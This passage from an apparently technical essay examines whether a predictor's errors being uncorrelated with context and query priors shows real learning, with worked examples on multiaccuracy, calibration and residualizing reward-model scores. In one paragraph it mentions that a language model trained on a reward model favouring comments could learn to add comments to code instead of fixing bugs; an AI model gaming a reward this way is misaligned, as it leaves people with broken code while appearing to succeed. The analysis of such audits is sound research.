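Pooling the data can also hide differences between forecasters. Bordalo and colleagues note that persistently optimistic forecasters tend to forecast too high and then revise downwards, which makes the pooled coefficient more negative. When the researchers gave each forecaster a separate intercept, the number of series with overreaction rose from 14 to 16.

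Economists still disagree about the results for individual forecasters. Jeff Fuhrer examined individual responses in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a European counterpart and a survey of US consumers, and found that respondents significantly underreact to new information. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found that the individual coefficients for inflation forecasts are unstable, which they consider inconsistent with both rational expectations and the overreaction model. The regression can show that errors and revisions were correlated in a given data set, but explaining the correlation requires further evidence.

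### Base rates that differ between training and testing

A predictor can learn everything there is to learn from its training data and still fail the check because the test data has different success rates. This can easily happen when researchers *balance* the training data by selecting examples so that half are successes and half are failures.

Zhang and colleagues balanced V0's training queries in this way but left each policy's natural success rate unchanged in the contexts. They drew between 200 and 800 training queries per checkpoint, depending on how capable the policy was, which suggests that they balanced each checkpoint separately. In one of their two set-ups, the test data were the policy's attempts during its own training, where the share of successes changes as the policy improves.

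Balancing each policy separately removes the link between the context prior and the outcome. In the balanced data, the weak policy and the strong policy both succeed half the time, so a predictor learns that a strong record says nothing about the overall chance of success. To work out the effect on a particular query, it is easiest to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Balancing keeps a larger share of whichever outcome is rarer for that policy, which changes the odds to

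$$\text{balanced odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{1 - \mu(C)}{\mu(C)}$$

The table applies this to the example. The third column shows what an ideal predictor would output if its training data were balanced within each policy.

| Pair | True rate | Prediction after balancing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, A | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Weak, B | 0.1 | 0.21 | +0.11 |
| Strong, A | 0.6 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
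| Strong, B | 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.17 |

The errors' covariance with the context prior is −0.034, almost as far from zero as the constant prediction's −0.04, and the Pearson correlation is −0.98. Yet this predictor has learned how each policy's chances differ between the two queries. Multiplying its odds by μ(C)/(1 − μ(C)) recovers all four true rates exactly. The effect on V0 would be in the same direction but not identical, because V0's outcomes are averages of ten attempts and part of its training only compares queries within the same context.

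Balancing the whole training set at once has a milder effect. It multiplies the odds by the same number for every policy, which moves all predictions in the same direction. Predictions near 0.5 move further than those near 0 or 1, so the errors may still correlate with the priors, and the sign of that correlation depends on where the predictions lie.

To tell whether sampling caused the correlation, we can run the check on fresh data selected in the same way as the training data. If the correlation disappears, the predictor fits the distribution it was trained on, and the correlation came from the difference in base rates between the training data and the original test data. If it remains, the predictor is itself flawed or lacks information that the prior contains.

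### Forecasters with unequal costs

The proof that an ideal predictor passes the check also assumes that the aim is to predict the average outcome. A forecaster may have good reason to aim at something else. Suppose a router's owner finds it twice as costly to overrate a policy that then fails as to underrate one that then succeeds. If p is the true success rate and the squared error counts w times as much after a failure, the prediction with the lowest expected cost is

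$$\hat{y} = \frac{p}{p + w(1 - p)}$$

This divides the true odds by w, so unequal costs have the same effect as a change in the base rate. With w = 2, the four predictions in the example fall from 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.33, 0.05, 0.43 and 0.67. The errors relative to the true rates have a Pearson correlation of −0.46 with the context prior, though a covariance of only about −0.005. This correlation appears even though the predictor has the correct rates and is doing what its owner wants.

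In this case, the average error of −0.13 reveals the cause. Bordalo and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that unequal costs do not explain their results. Such costs could produce overreaction if uncertainty varied over time, but they would also make forecasts too high or too low on average. For most series, the average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main exceptions were interest rates, which fell over the period while forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend. However, an average error near zero can't rule out a changed base rate, since the example with balancing inside each policy has an average error of only −0.02.

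Reputation can have a similar effect. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider a forecaster who knows the best forecast but is penalized for changing her published one, perhaps because clients prefer a consistent story. If the penalty is α times the squared revision, the best compromise leaves an error of −α times the revision, plus unpredictable noise. The regression coefficient is then −α, which looks just like slow learning. A forecaster who wants to stand out has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate what only she knows. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the overreaction they found, because the overreaction also appears in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants are anonymous.

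## What a zero correlation does not show

An ideal predictor's errors are uncorrelated with both priors, but so are the errors of many predictors that are far from ideal, including some shortcuts that the check should catch.

### Prior-only predictors that pass

A rule that uses only the context and ignores the query can pass the context check with a correlation of exactly 0. In the example with two policies and two queries, the rule that outputs μ(C) has errors relative to the true rates of −0.2 and +0.2 for the weak policy and +0.1 and −0.1 for the strong one. These errors cancel within each policy, so their covariance with the context prior is exactly 0, and their Spearman correlation with it is also 0.

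This follows from the proof about ideal predictors, which applies to any set of inputs. Someone who knows only which policy will attempt the query can do no better than predict that policy's average success rate. This rule is the ideal predictor for that input, so its errors have zero covariance with every function of that input. Replacing μ(C) in the test with its square, or with any other fact about the policy, would not expose the shortcut.

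The query check detects the first shortcut because the errors have a covariance of −0.0025 with D(x). But a second shortcut, the additive rule μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5, passes both checks because its errors of +0.15 and −0.15 cancel within each policy and within each query.

| Predictor | Weak, A | Weak, B | Strong, A | Strong, B | Cov. with μ(C) | Cov. with D(x) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
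| Ideal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.0025 | 0.25 |
| μ(C) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.0025 | 0.21 |
| μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.2075 |
| Interaction reversed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |

The additive rule omits the interaction. Only its D(x) term depends on the query, so it ranks the queries in the same order for every policy. It therefore gives the strong policy a better chance on A than on B, although the strong policy's chance is actually better on B.

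For any data distribution, the weighted sum a + b·μ(C) + c·D(x) with the lowest mean squared error has errors that are uncorrelated with both priors. This follows from the same first-order conditions that make a least-squares model's training errors uncorrelated with its features. Here the error is averaged over the whole distribution, not just a training sample, so testing on fresh data makes no difference. The best linear fit on the two priors passes even if success depends on them nonlinearly.

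Much worse predictors pass as well. A predictor for the example consists of four numbers, and each zero covariance is one equation that they must satisfy. Two equations leave two things free. One is a constant offset, and the other is how much of the interaction the predictor includes:

$$\hat{y} = \mu(C) + D(x) - 0.5 + t\,I(x, C)$$

Here I(x, C) is the interaction, which is +0.15 or −0.15, and t can be any number that keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. The errors relative to the true rates are (t − 1)·I(x, C), which have zero covariance with both priors for every t. The ideal predictor has t = 1, and the additive rule has t = 0.

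In the last row of the table, t is −1 and the predictor has learned the interaction backwards. It ranks the two queries in the wrong order for both policies. Its Brier score of 0.275 is worse than the constant prediction's, even though the constant prediction fails both covariance checks.

Real data leaves far more room for this. In the stricter of their two set-ups, Zhang and colleagues had about 247 checkpoints per model architecture and about 200 test queries per checkpoint, or roughly 49,000 predictions per architecture. The check still imposes only two equations on those predictions.

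### The inference to "robust causal reasoning"

Zhang and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the check. They start by splitting the ideal prediction into a baseline that depends on the two priors and an interaction that covers everything else:

$$V^*(x, C) = \Phi\big(\mu(C), D(x)\big) + \Delta(x, C)$$

They then argue that when both correlations settle near zero, the remaining errors must be irreducible random noise, independent of the policy's history and of how often other policies solve the query. They conclude from this that the model has moved from shortcut learning to "robust causal reasoning".

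We can write any function of the query and the context in the equation's form by defining Δ as the remainder after Φ. The equation describes the ideal predictor, and is not evidence that the trained predictor has learned Δ.

A zero correlation between a predictor's errors and a policy's average does not show that the errors are independent of the policy's history. Correlation can miss non-linear relationships, and the history contains much more than the average, such as which kinds of query the policy tends to fail.

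Even if the errors were independent of each prior, they might not be noise. Suppose each policy attempts each query so many times that the measured outcome equals the true rate, so luck plays no part. The additive rule's errors are then +0.15 and −0.15 equally often for both the weak and the strong policy, and for both query A and query B. Neither prior alone helps predict the error, but the policy and the query together determine it exactly, so all of it is avoidable. To conclude that only noise remains, we would need to know that the errors have zero covariance with every function of the query and the context, and only the ideal predictor meets that condition.

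The conclusion about reasoning also fails, because the additive rule passes the test with no interaction. The word "causal" is misleading too, because *V0* uses it for a statistical quantity, the amount of information the query provides about the outcome once the context is known. A predictor that has learned only which queries are easy for everyone can have some of this information.

Zhang and colleagues plot the two correlations during training, and both approach zero. A predictor that learns shortcuts could produce a similar plot. Suppose it first predicts a constant 0.5, then learns μ(C), and finally adds D(x). In the example, the context residual goes from −0.89 to 0 and stays there, while the query residual goes from 0 to −0.45 and back to 0. Both end at zero because the predictor has fully incorporated both priors.

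Zero covariances do support a weaker conclusion, that no linear correction based on these two priors would make the predictions more accurate. The predictor gives neither prior too little nor too much weight, at least on average and in a linear sense. This rules out predictors like the constant 0.5. But Zhang and colleagues use Spearman correlation, which doesn't quite support even this conclusion, since the constant's query residual is zero although the covariance is not.

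Several of the same researchers later described V0's errors quite differently. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use V0 to help train a language model by reinforcement learning, where the training method needs an estimate of the model's average reward on each query. They combine V0's prediction with the average reward from a small number of actual attempts, initially as few as four. The best weight for the attempts is

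$$w = \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where the bias is the difference between V0's prediction and the true average reward, and σ² is the variance of the attempts' average due to luck. If luck in the attempts were the only source of V0's errors, the bias would be zero for every query. The best weight for the attempts would then be zero too, and there would be no reason to combine the two estimates.

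The follow-up describes V0's predictions as subject to "systematic bias (or hallucinations)", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that V0 had only noise left to remove. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier claim, because the follow-up mainly concerns queries unlike those V0 was trained on, and some bias is unavoidable when V0 sees only a sample of each policy's record.

### A multiaccurate predictor can be useless

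Testing the errors against more functions helps less than one might expect. *Panprediction* (2025) gives the simplest illustration, restated here in terms of queries. A policy always solves one query and never solves another, and the two are equally common. A predictor that predicts the reverse is wrong every time, but its errors are −1 and +1, which average zero, so it is perfectly multiaccurate for a class that contains only the constant function.

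Casacuberta and colleagues prove a more surprising result, in which the class is rich and contains a function that predicts the outcomes fairly well. They measure how well a function c, with values between −1 and 1, predicts the outcomes by

$$\mathrm{cor}(y, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[c \cdot (2y - 1)\big]$$

where 2y − 1 is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If c always guesses +1 or −1, this is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. A function that guesses right 75% of the time therefore has a correlation of 1/2.

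They prove that a perfectly multiaccurate predictor can be worthless for predicting outcomes, even when the class contains a function with a correlation of 1/2 with the outcome. The proof uses a majority vote of three yes-or-no variables, which we can translate into policies and queries. Suppose a policy is either strong or weak, a query is either easy or hard, and the query's topic either suits the policy or doesn't. All eight combinations are equally common. The policy solves the query when at least two of the three factors are in its favour. The predictor applies the same rule, except that it counts a suitable topic against the policy and an unsuitable one in its favour.

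| Policy and query | Outcome, topic suits | Outcome, topic doesn't suit | Prediction, topic suits | Prediction, topic doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong, hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak, easy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak, hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors average zero in every row, so they are uncorrelated with every function of the policy's strength and the query's difficulty, including both priors, their squares and their product. But the predictor outputs 1 in four of the eight cases and 0 in the other four, and two cases in each group are successes. The prediction alone is therefore no better than a coin toss at identifying successes, and transforming it would not help. The simple rule that strong policies succeed and weak ones fail is right 75% of the time.

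The predictions still contain the information in the priors, since regressing them on the priors gives the ideal predictor's fitted values. But recovering that information requires knowing the priors, so a router that receives only the predictions can't do it.

Adding more priors to the check reduces the number of patterns that can go wrong unnoticed, but some will remain. Casacuberta and colleagues extend the theorem to a broad range of classes, assuming, as most modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. In their construction, the true success rate combines a pattern that the class can detect with a second pattern that looks random to every function in the class. The predictor gets the first pattern right and reverses the second.

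### When multiaccuracy does guarantee something

The figure of 1/2 turns out to be a threshold. If some function in the class has correlation α with the outcomes, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that every multiaccurate predictor with zero tolerance satisfies

$$\mathrm{cor}(y,\ 2\hat{y} - 1) \ge 2\alpha - 1$$

which guarantees something only when α is above 1/2. With a tolerance of τ, the guarantee is lower by 2τ.

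The reason is easiest to see when the outcomes, the predictions and the function c are all yes-or-no answers. A correlation of α means that c disagrees with the outcomes in a fraction (1 − α)/2 of cases. Under multiaccuracy, c has the same correlation with the predictions, so it disagrees with them equally often. When a prediction differs from the outcome, c must disagree with one of the two, so predictions and outcomes differ in at most a fraction 1 − α of cases. Their correlation is therefore at least 1 − 2(1 − α), or 2α − 1.

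For example, if a function in the class guesses right 90% of the time, α is 0.8 and the guarantee is 0.6, which means the predictor is right at least 80% of the time. If the function is right only 75% of the time, the guarantee disappears. The topics example reaches this limit because the crude rule disagrees with the outcomes in one quarter of cases and with the predictions in a different quarter.

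This threshold is high for the context prior. Zhang and colleagues tested V0 as a router among 11 language models whose average success rates across 12 benchmarks ranged from about 35% to 68%. In such a test, a rule based only on which model answers the query would have a correlation with the outcomes of at most about 0.35. Query difficulty may be a better predictor, since some queries are solved by nearly every model and others by hardly any.

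### What calibration adds

A predictor is *calibrated* if its predictions match the success rates of the cases that receive them. Of all the cases with a prediction of 0.7, for example, 70% should be successes. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \hat{y}] = \hat{y}$$

The predictor that treats topics backwards is badly calibrated, because half of the cases where it outputs 1 are failures. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If half of all attempts succeed, a constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish queries that are likely to succeed from those that are likely to fail.

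Calibration and multiaccuracy are much stronger together. Casacuberta and colleagues turn a predictor into a guesser that guesses success when the prediction is above 0.5 and failure when it is below. If the predictor is both calibrated and multiaccurate, the guesser's correlation with the outcomes is at least as high as that of the best function in the class. In the example with topics, this guarantees that the guesses are right at least 75% of the time, whereas multiaccuracy alone allowed them to be right only 50% of the time.

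Calibration makes predictions far from 0.5 informative: when a calibrated prediction is 0.9, guessing success is right 90% of the time. The guesser's correlation with the outcomes is therefore twice the average distance between the predictions and 0.5. Multiaccuracy puts a lower bound on this distance. If a function in the class has correlation α with the outcomes, it must have the same correlation with the predictions, which is possible only if their average distance from 0.5 is at least α/2. The guesser's correlation is then at least α.

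For squared error, a weaker condition than calibration is enough. Suppose the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with both priors and with the predictions themselves. The last requirement is the one that Mincer and Zarnowitz tested by checking whether the slope of outcomes on forecasts equals 1. Any weighted sum L of the priors and a constant then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(L - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\hat{y} - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(L - \hat{y})^2]$$

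because the error is orthogonal to every part of ŷ − L. The predictor's Brier score is therefore at least as good as that of the best linear rule based on the priors. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* proves a version of this for calibrated multiaccurate predictors and a wide family of loss functions.

In the example with two policies and two queries, the average of the error times the prediction is 0.0225·t(t − 1), which is zero only when t is 0 (the additive rule) or 1 (the ideal predictor). The extra condition therefore rules out the predictor that reversed the interaction, but not the additive rule.

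The additive rule would fail a test of full calibration in that example, but only because all four pairs receive different predictions. With realistic data, many pairs receive similar predictions and their interactions can cancel. This happens in the example with topics, where the additive rule predicts 1 for strong policies on easy queries, 0 for weak policies on hard ones and 0.5 for everything else. Each prediction matches the actual success rate.

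| Predictor in the example with topics | Errors uncorrelated with both priors | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| μ(C) | Only with μ(C) | Yes | 0.1875 |
| μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.125 |
| Topic treated backwards | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Calibration is still worth adding, since it rules out the worst predictor in the table and takes fairly little data to achieve. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) compares the training data it needs with that needed for *multicalibration*, a stronger condition that requires calibration within every group in the class as well as overall. For a class of moderate size, reducing the error to ε takes a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε^2.5 for calibrated multiaccuracy and 1/ε³ for multicalibration. For an ε of 0.01, that is 100,000 compared with a million,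 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The lower figure requires a predictor that partly randomizes its outputs, and without randomization it rises to about 215,000.

Multicalibration would not expose the additive rule, however. In the example with topics, the rule is the ideal predictor given only the policy's strength and the query's difficulty, so it is calibrated within every group defined by those two facts. Only a test that also uses the topic, or something related to it, can detect that the rule omits the topic.

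## Uncorrelated errors and uncorrelated predictions

Residual orthogonality requires a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with the prior. This is easy to confuse with requiring the predictions themselves to be uncorrelated with the prior. If the prior is correlated with the outcome, no predictor can meet both requirements.

In the example with two policies and two queries, the ideal predictor outputs the four true rates, which have a correlation of +0.78 with the context prior. They should correlate, because the strong policy does succeed more often. Suppose someone takes the correlation as a sign of bias and removes it by subtracting μ(C) − 0.5 from every prediction.

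| Pair | True rate | Prediction after subtraction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Weak, B | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Strong, A | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Strong, B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The average prediction is now 0.5 for both policies, so the predictions are uncorrelated with the context prior. But the errors now have a covariance of −0.04 with it, the same as for the constant prediction of 0.5. This is unavoidable, because the errors' covariance with the prior is the predictions' covariance, now zero, minus the outcomes' covariance, which is still 0.04. The Brier score rises from 0.185 to 0.225, worse than the 0.21 from outputting μ(C). A router using these predictions would send query A to the weak policy even if both policies cost the same, although the strong one is slightly better at it.

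The subtraction doesn't change how queries rank for a single policy, because it shifts all of that policy's predictions by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish "information acquisition", which they consider valid, from "shortcut dependency", which they don't. They call it a common misconception that a debiased predictor should ignore how capable a policy is or how hard a query is, because "these priors are valid components of the ground truth". In their scheme, a predictor can use the priors to any extent, as long as its errors don't correlate with them.

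The word "dependency" doesn't quite fit, since the rule that outputs μ(C) passes the context check and the constant prediction fails it. Zhang and colleagues also blur their own distinction when they describe part of V0's training as a way to decouple "the prediction from the context prior". Taken literally, this phrase describes the harmful subtraction in the table. But this part of the training only compares queries within the same context, and V0 also trains on a second loss that penalizes inaccurate probabilities.

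### When a feature should not affect the score

Sometimes it makes sense to remove a feature's influence from the predictions. A *reward model* scores answers, usually by estimating which ones people would prefer, and developers use the scores to train language models. If the score is supposed to measure whether code works, comments in the code should not affect it. If commented code gets higher scores anyway, the language model could learn to add comments instead of fixing bugs.

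A common remedy is *residualization*. It fits a regression that predicts the score from surface features, such as length, and subtracts the fitted part. For a score s and a single feature g, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - b\,(g - \mathbb{E}[g]), \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

The correction for a predictor whose errors correlate with g has the same form, but uses the error e instead of s in the formula for b. For the ideal predictor and the context prior, this correction gives b = 0 and leaves the predictions unchanged, whereas residualization gives b = 1 and produces the bad predictions in the table.

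Testing whether errors are uncorrelated with a feature requires outcomes, because errors can't be computed without them. Residualization needs only the scores and the features, so it is easier to apply. But it removes everything in the score that varies linearly with the feature, including any useful information.

If the feature is uncorrelated with the true outcome, then Cov(s, g) equals Cov(e, g) and the two corrections are identical. Making the predictions uncorrelated with the feature then loses nothing useful.

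### A reward model that favours commented code

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, constructed a case of this kind. They tested a public reward model on 353 short Python problems with four solutions each: a correct one, a buggy one that differed by a single change, and a copy of each with added comments. They ran every solution through the problem's tests. Half of the commented solutions were correct and half were buggy, so the comments carried no information about correctness.

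One problem asks for the cubes of the numbers in a list. The correct solution, which computes x ** 3, scored −0.984, and the buggy one, which computes x ** 4, scored −1.131. Adding comments to the buggy solution raised its score to −0.955, higher than the uncommented correct solution.

The table shows the results over all the problems, before and after Weon and Kang subtracted the part of the score that surface features could predict.

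| | Original score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| How often plain correct code beats commented buggy code | 0.507 | 0.586 |
| How often commented correct code beats plain buggy code | 0.615 | 0.550 |
| Effect of comments on the score of correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of comments on the score of buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, both plain | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, both commented | +0.087 | +0.084 |

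If comments had no effect on the scores, the first two rates would be equal. The subtraction reduced the gap between them from 0.108 to 0.037 (the rounded rates in the table give 0.036). The remaining effects of comments were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimates were too imprecise for Weon and Kang to claim they had removed the effects completely. The margins between correct and buggy code barely changed, which Weon and Kang attribute to the balanced design.

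The reward model didn't become noticeably better at recognizing correct code. The average of the first two rates rose only from 0.561 to 0.568, and the AUC over all the solutions from 0.529 to 0.530. The subtraction made the model's mistakes depend less on comments but barely changed the number of mistakes.

The result also depended on the choice of features. When Weon and Kang subtracted only the effect of length, the bonus for adding comments to correct code grew from about 0.08 to 0.62. Length was a poor guide because the reward model penalized a single bare comment line while rewarding a longer description at the top of the function. A larger set of features worked for both styles, but on three new styles of comment the same correction overshot for one, reduced the effect for another and increased it for the third.

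### When the feature carries real information

Weon and Kang also tried residualization on existing data sets, where they could not control how the features related to the labels. In one test, a model scored sentences by their relevance to a question, and human annotators had marked which sentences contained the answer. The surface features included the sentence's length and how many words it shared with the question. These features alone predicted the annotators' labels with an AUC of 0.813.

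As intended, the subtraction reduced the correlation between the scores and a prediction based on surface features, from 0.627 to 0.027. But the scores' AUC over all sentences fell from 0.932 to 0.836. This is probably because a sentence that shares words with the question is more likely to answer it, so the subtraction discarded useful information.

The AUC did rise, from 0.706 to 0.882, on the subset of sentences whose surface features pointed to the wrong label. Weon and Kang found the same pattern in other data sets, and in every one where the subset improved, the AUC over the full data fell. Improvement on such a subset is weak evidence because it contains only cases where the surface features mislead. In a simulation where the irrelevant feature had no influence on the score, the subtraction still raised the subset's AUC from 0.903 to 0.987, while the overall AUC fell from 0.973 to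 0.748. Users also can't apply the correction only where it helps, since identifying the subset requires the true labels.

Another experiment shows more directly how a harmless subtraction becomes harmful. Weon and Kang asked three Claude models to rate the correctness of the same Python solutions from 0 to 100. They then chose one correct and one buggy solution per problem and varied how often the correct one was the commented one. Each solution kept the same rating, and only the selection changed. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

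| Correlation between comments and correctness | Variance in ratings that surface features explain | Correct solution rated higher, original | Correct solution rated higher, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| 0.80 | 47% | 97.6% | 80.5% |
| 1.00 | 71% | 97.9% | 70.5% |

The first row shows no sign that comments affected Opus 5's ratings overall. In the last row, someone who saw only the ratings and the features might still conclude that it judged code largely by its comments. An accurate judge's scores will correlate with anything that correlates with the truth, just as the ideal predictor's outputs correlate with the context prior.

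Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a similar correction for language models that compare answers. In their simulation, the correction helped less as the correlation between true quality and the presentation feature grew, and it became harmful at a correlation of about 0.45. This threshold depends on how strongly the irrelevant feature influences the score. In Weon and Kang's simulation, it was about 0.49 when the influence was strong, but only 0.28 when the influence was a third as large, because there was less bias to remove.

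Measuring the correlation with true quality requires trustworthy labels, so Xu and colleagues use a small set of them to test whether the correction improves agreement with those labels. The correction helped on one benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs and hurt on two others.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed features from reward models' internal activations instead of from their final scores. They found a direction in the activations that corresponded to a feature such as length, and deleted the part along that direction. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. But they could not reduce the models' tendency to favour answers that agree with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing it for right suggestions or causing other problems.

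Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to eliminate the preference for long answers, penalized length instead. These models could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers wanted length to make no difference to scores when correctness was held fixed. This condition allows long answers to score higher on average if they are more often correct, whereas requiring zero correlation between scores and length would not.

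### What a linear subtraction leaves behind

Even when a feature is irrelevant, residualization may not remove its influence completely. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained language models to predict human preferences from text, such as which stories readers upvoted and which papers a conference accepted. They wanted to know how much of these preferences people cannot put into words. A model might instead be using irrelevant features, such as when someone posted a joke, so the researchers listed these features for each task and subtracted the part of the model's score that a linear regression on them could predict.

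After the subtraction, linear models could not recover any information about the features from the adjusted scores. But in seven of 13 tasks, more flexible models still found a relationship that accounted for 2 to 11% of the variance in the adjusted scores. Before the subtraction, the features had accounted for 20 to 57%.

Zero correlation rules out only a linear trend. Scores that are low for both very short and very long stories can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it.

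The subtraction can even make a feature easier to recover. In one of Weon and Kang's tests, on whether one sentence follows from another, they used a flexible model to recover, from the score alone, a prediction based on surface features. Its AUC rose from 0.581 before the subtraction to 0.827 after it. They explain that the adjusted score carries information about the estimate that was subtracted. For example, if scores are nearly always 0 or 1, subtracting 0.03 from one text's score of 1 and 0.07 from another's gives 0.97 and 0.93, and this difference reveals something about the texts' features that the original scores did not.

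Residualization can also remove too much. Subtracting 70 features lowered the AUC for predicting story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, and subtracting 58 lowered it for jokes from 0.747 to 0.641. Spangher and colleagues note that a longer story may also be a better one, so some of the loss reflects real quality, and they treat the adjusted figures as lower bounds. Some of the loss also comes from noise in estimating the regression. Subtracting shuffled features, which contain no information, still reproduced up to 26% of the drop in ten tasks and 42 to 73% in the other three.

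### Why data cannot settle whether a feature is legitimate

Spangher and colleagues argue that statistics alone cannot determine whether a correlation is "spurious". Suppose long stories get more upvotes. This could be because longer stories have better plots, or because the website displays them more prominently. Either cause could produce the same data on texts, lengths and votes. Even with a complete account of the causes, someone would still have to argue that a particular cause is not part of what makes a story good.

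Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text and checked whether a supposed measure of quality still predicted the outcome. If a measure of a story's pacing still works on scrambled text, it must be measuring something else, such as vocabulary or length. But this doesn't show whether vocabulary or length should count. To decide that, they asked a language model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or only the circumstances in which it was collected, selected or presented. Some of the resulting decisions are debatable. When predicting which papers a conference accepted, they removed features such as grammatical slips and unidiomatic English, but a reviewer might reasonably consider clear writing part of a paper's quality.

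Weon and Kang could treat comments as irrelevant because they defined correctness as passing the tests. They don't claim that comments are irrelevant to every aspect of code quality, and a programmer maintaining the code may well want them.

The same is true of the two priors. Both are legitimate for predicting whether a policy will solve a query, so the errors should be uncorrelated with them, but the predictions need not be. Someone looking for queries on which a policy does unexpectedly well needs the interaction instead, and gets it by subtracting both priors from the predictions. For the weak policy on query A, this turns a prediction of 0.5 into an interaction of +0.15. The records of past attempts are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide which number to report.

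## Estimating the priors and the correlation

The examples so far use true success rates, which nobody knows in practice. To run the check, we have to estimate both priors from records of past attempts, then estimate a correlation from a limited number of errors. Some natural ways of making these estimates cause an ideal predictor to fail the check, and others let a bad one pass.

### Keeping the tested outcome out of the prior

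The difficulty prior D(x) averages the outcomes of all M policies that attempted query x. If the outcome we are testing is one of the M, it affects both the error and D(x). A lucky success lowers the error and slightly raises D(x), so the two are negatively correlated even when the predictor is ideal.

For a policy and query with true success rate p, the ideal prediction is p and the error is p − y. The luck in y is independent of the luck in the other M − 1 outcomes, so only y's own share of the average matters:

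$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(p - y,\ D(x)\big) = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{M} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

With p = 0.5 and M = 10, the covariance is −0.025. The correlation depends on how much the true rates vary across queries. If every policy has an even chance on every query, D(x) varies only through sampling noise and the correlation is −1/√M, or about −0.32 for ten policies. If the true rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is about −0.19.

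The context prior has the same problem, with N in place of M, but a policy's record is usually much longer than the list of policies that tried a query. With 1,500 past outcomes, the covariance is at most about 0.0002 in absolute value.

Zhang and colleagues define both priors as averages over all recorded attempts, without leaving any out. If they ran the check in their stricter set-up, D(x) must have come from the test outcomes themselves, because that set-up keeps the test queries out of all the other data. But the effect was probably small. Averaging ten attempts into each outcome divides the variance due to luck by ten, so if 100 checkpoints attempted a query, the covariance at p = 0.5 would be only −0.00025. The effect would be much larger for someone who tests ten commercial models with one attempt each.

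The simplest remedy is to leave the tested outcome out. For the k-th policy, the average over the others is

$$D_{-k}(x) = \frac{M\,D(x) - y_k}{M - 1}$$

Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literacy*, took this precaution when predicting whether a person would correctly answer a question about a chart. They had answers from 1,083 people to 32 questions. For each person, they estimated a question's difficulty from everyone else's answers, and they computed the person's percentage of correct answers from earlier questions only. Leaving out one of 1,083 answers changes the difficulty estimate very little. But at the tenth question, a person's record has only nine answers, and including the tenth would bring back the covariance of −0.025 for someone with an even chance of answering correctly.

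Falessi and colleagues also recorded the median difficulty of the earlier questions, since a high percentage means less if those questions were easy. The context prior needs similar care when policies have attempted different queries, because a weak policy that attempted easy queries can have the same μ(C) as a strong policy that attempted hard ones.

Leaving one outcome out can itself make the errors correlate with the prior. Suppose ten policies attempt a query and five succeed. The average over the other nine is 4/9 for each policy that succeeded and 5/9 for each that failed, so within this query the prior determines the outcome exactly. If the predictor outputs 0.5 for all ten, its errors have a correlation of +1 with the prior.

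This cancels out across many queries because queries with lucky successes have higher averages and lower errors, so the pooled covariance for an ideal predictor is zero. But someone who computed the correlation separately for each query, or fitted a correction flexible enough to distinguish individual queries, would find a spurious pattern. It is safer to compute D(x) from one group of policies and run the check on another.

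### Noise in the priors

A prior estimated from separate data is still noisy. We can write the estimate as D(x) + u, where u is random variation in the attempts used to compute it. This variation is independent of the luck in the tested outcome, so an ideal predictor's error still has zero covariance with the estimate, and the noise doesn't cause false alarms.

It does make real problems harder to detect. The covariance with a flawed predictor's errors stays the same on average, but the prior now varies more, which multiplies the correlation by

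$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}}$$

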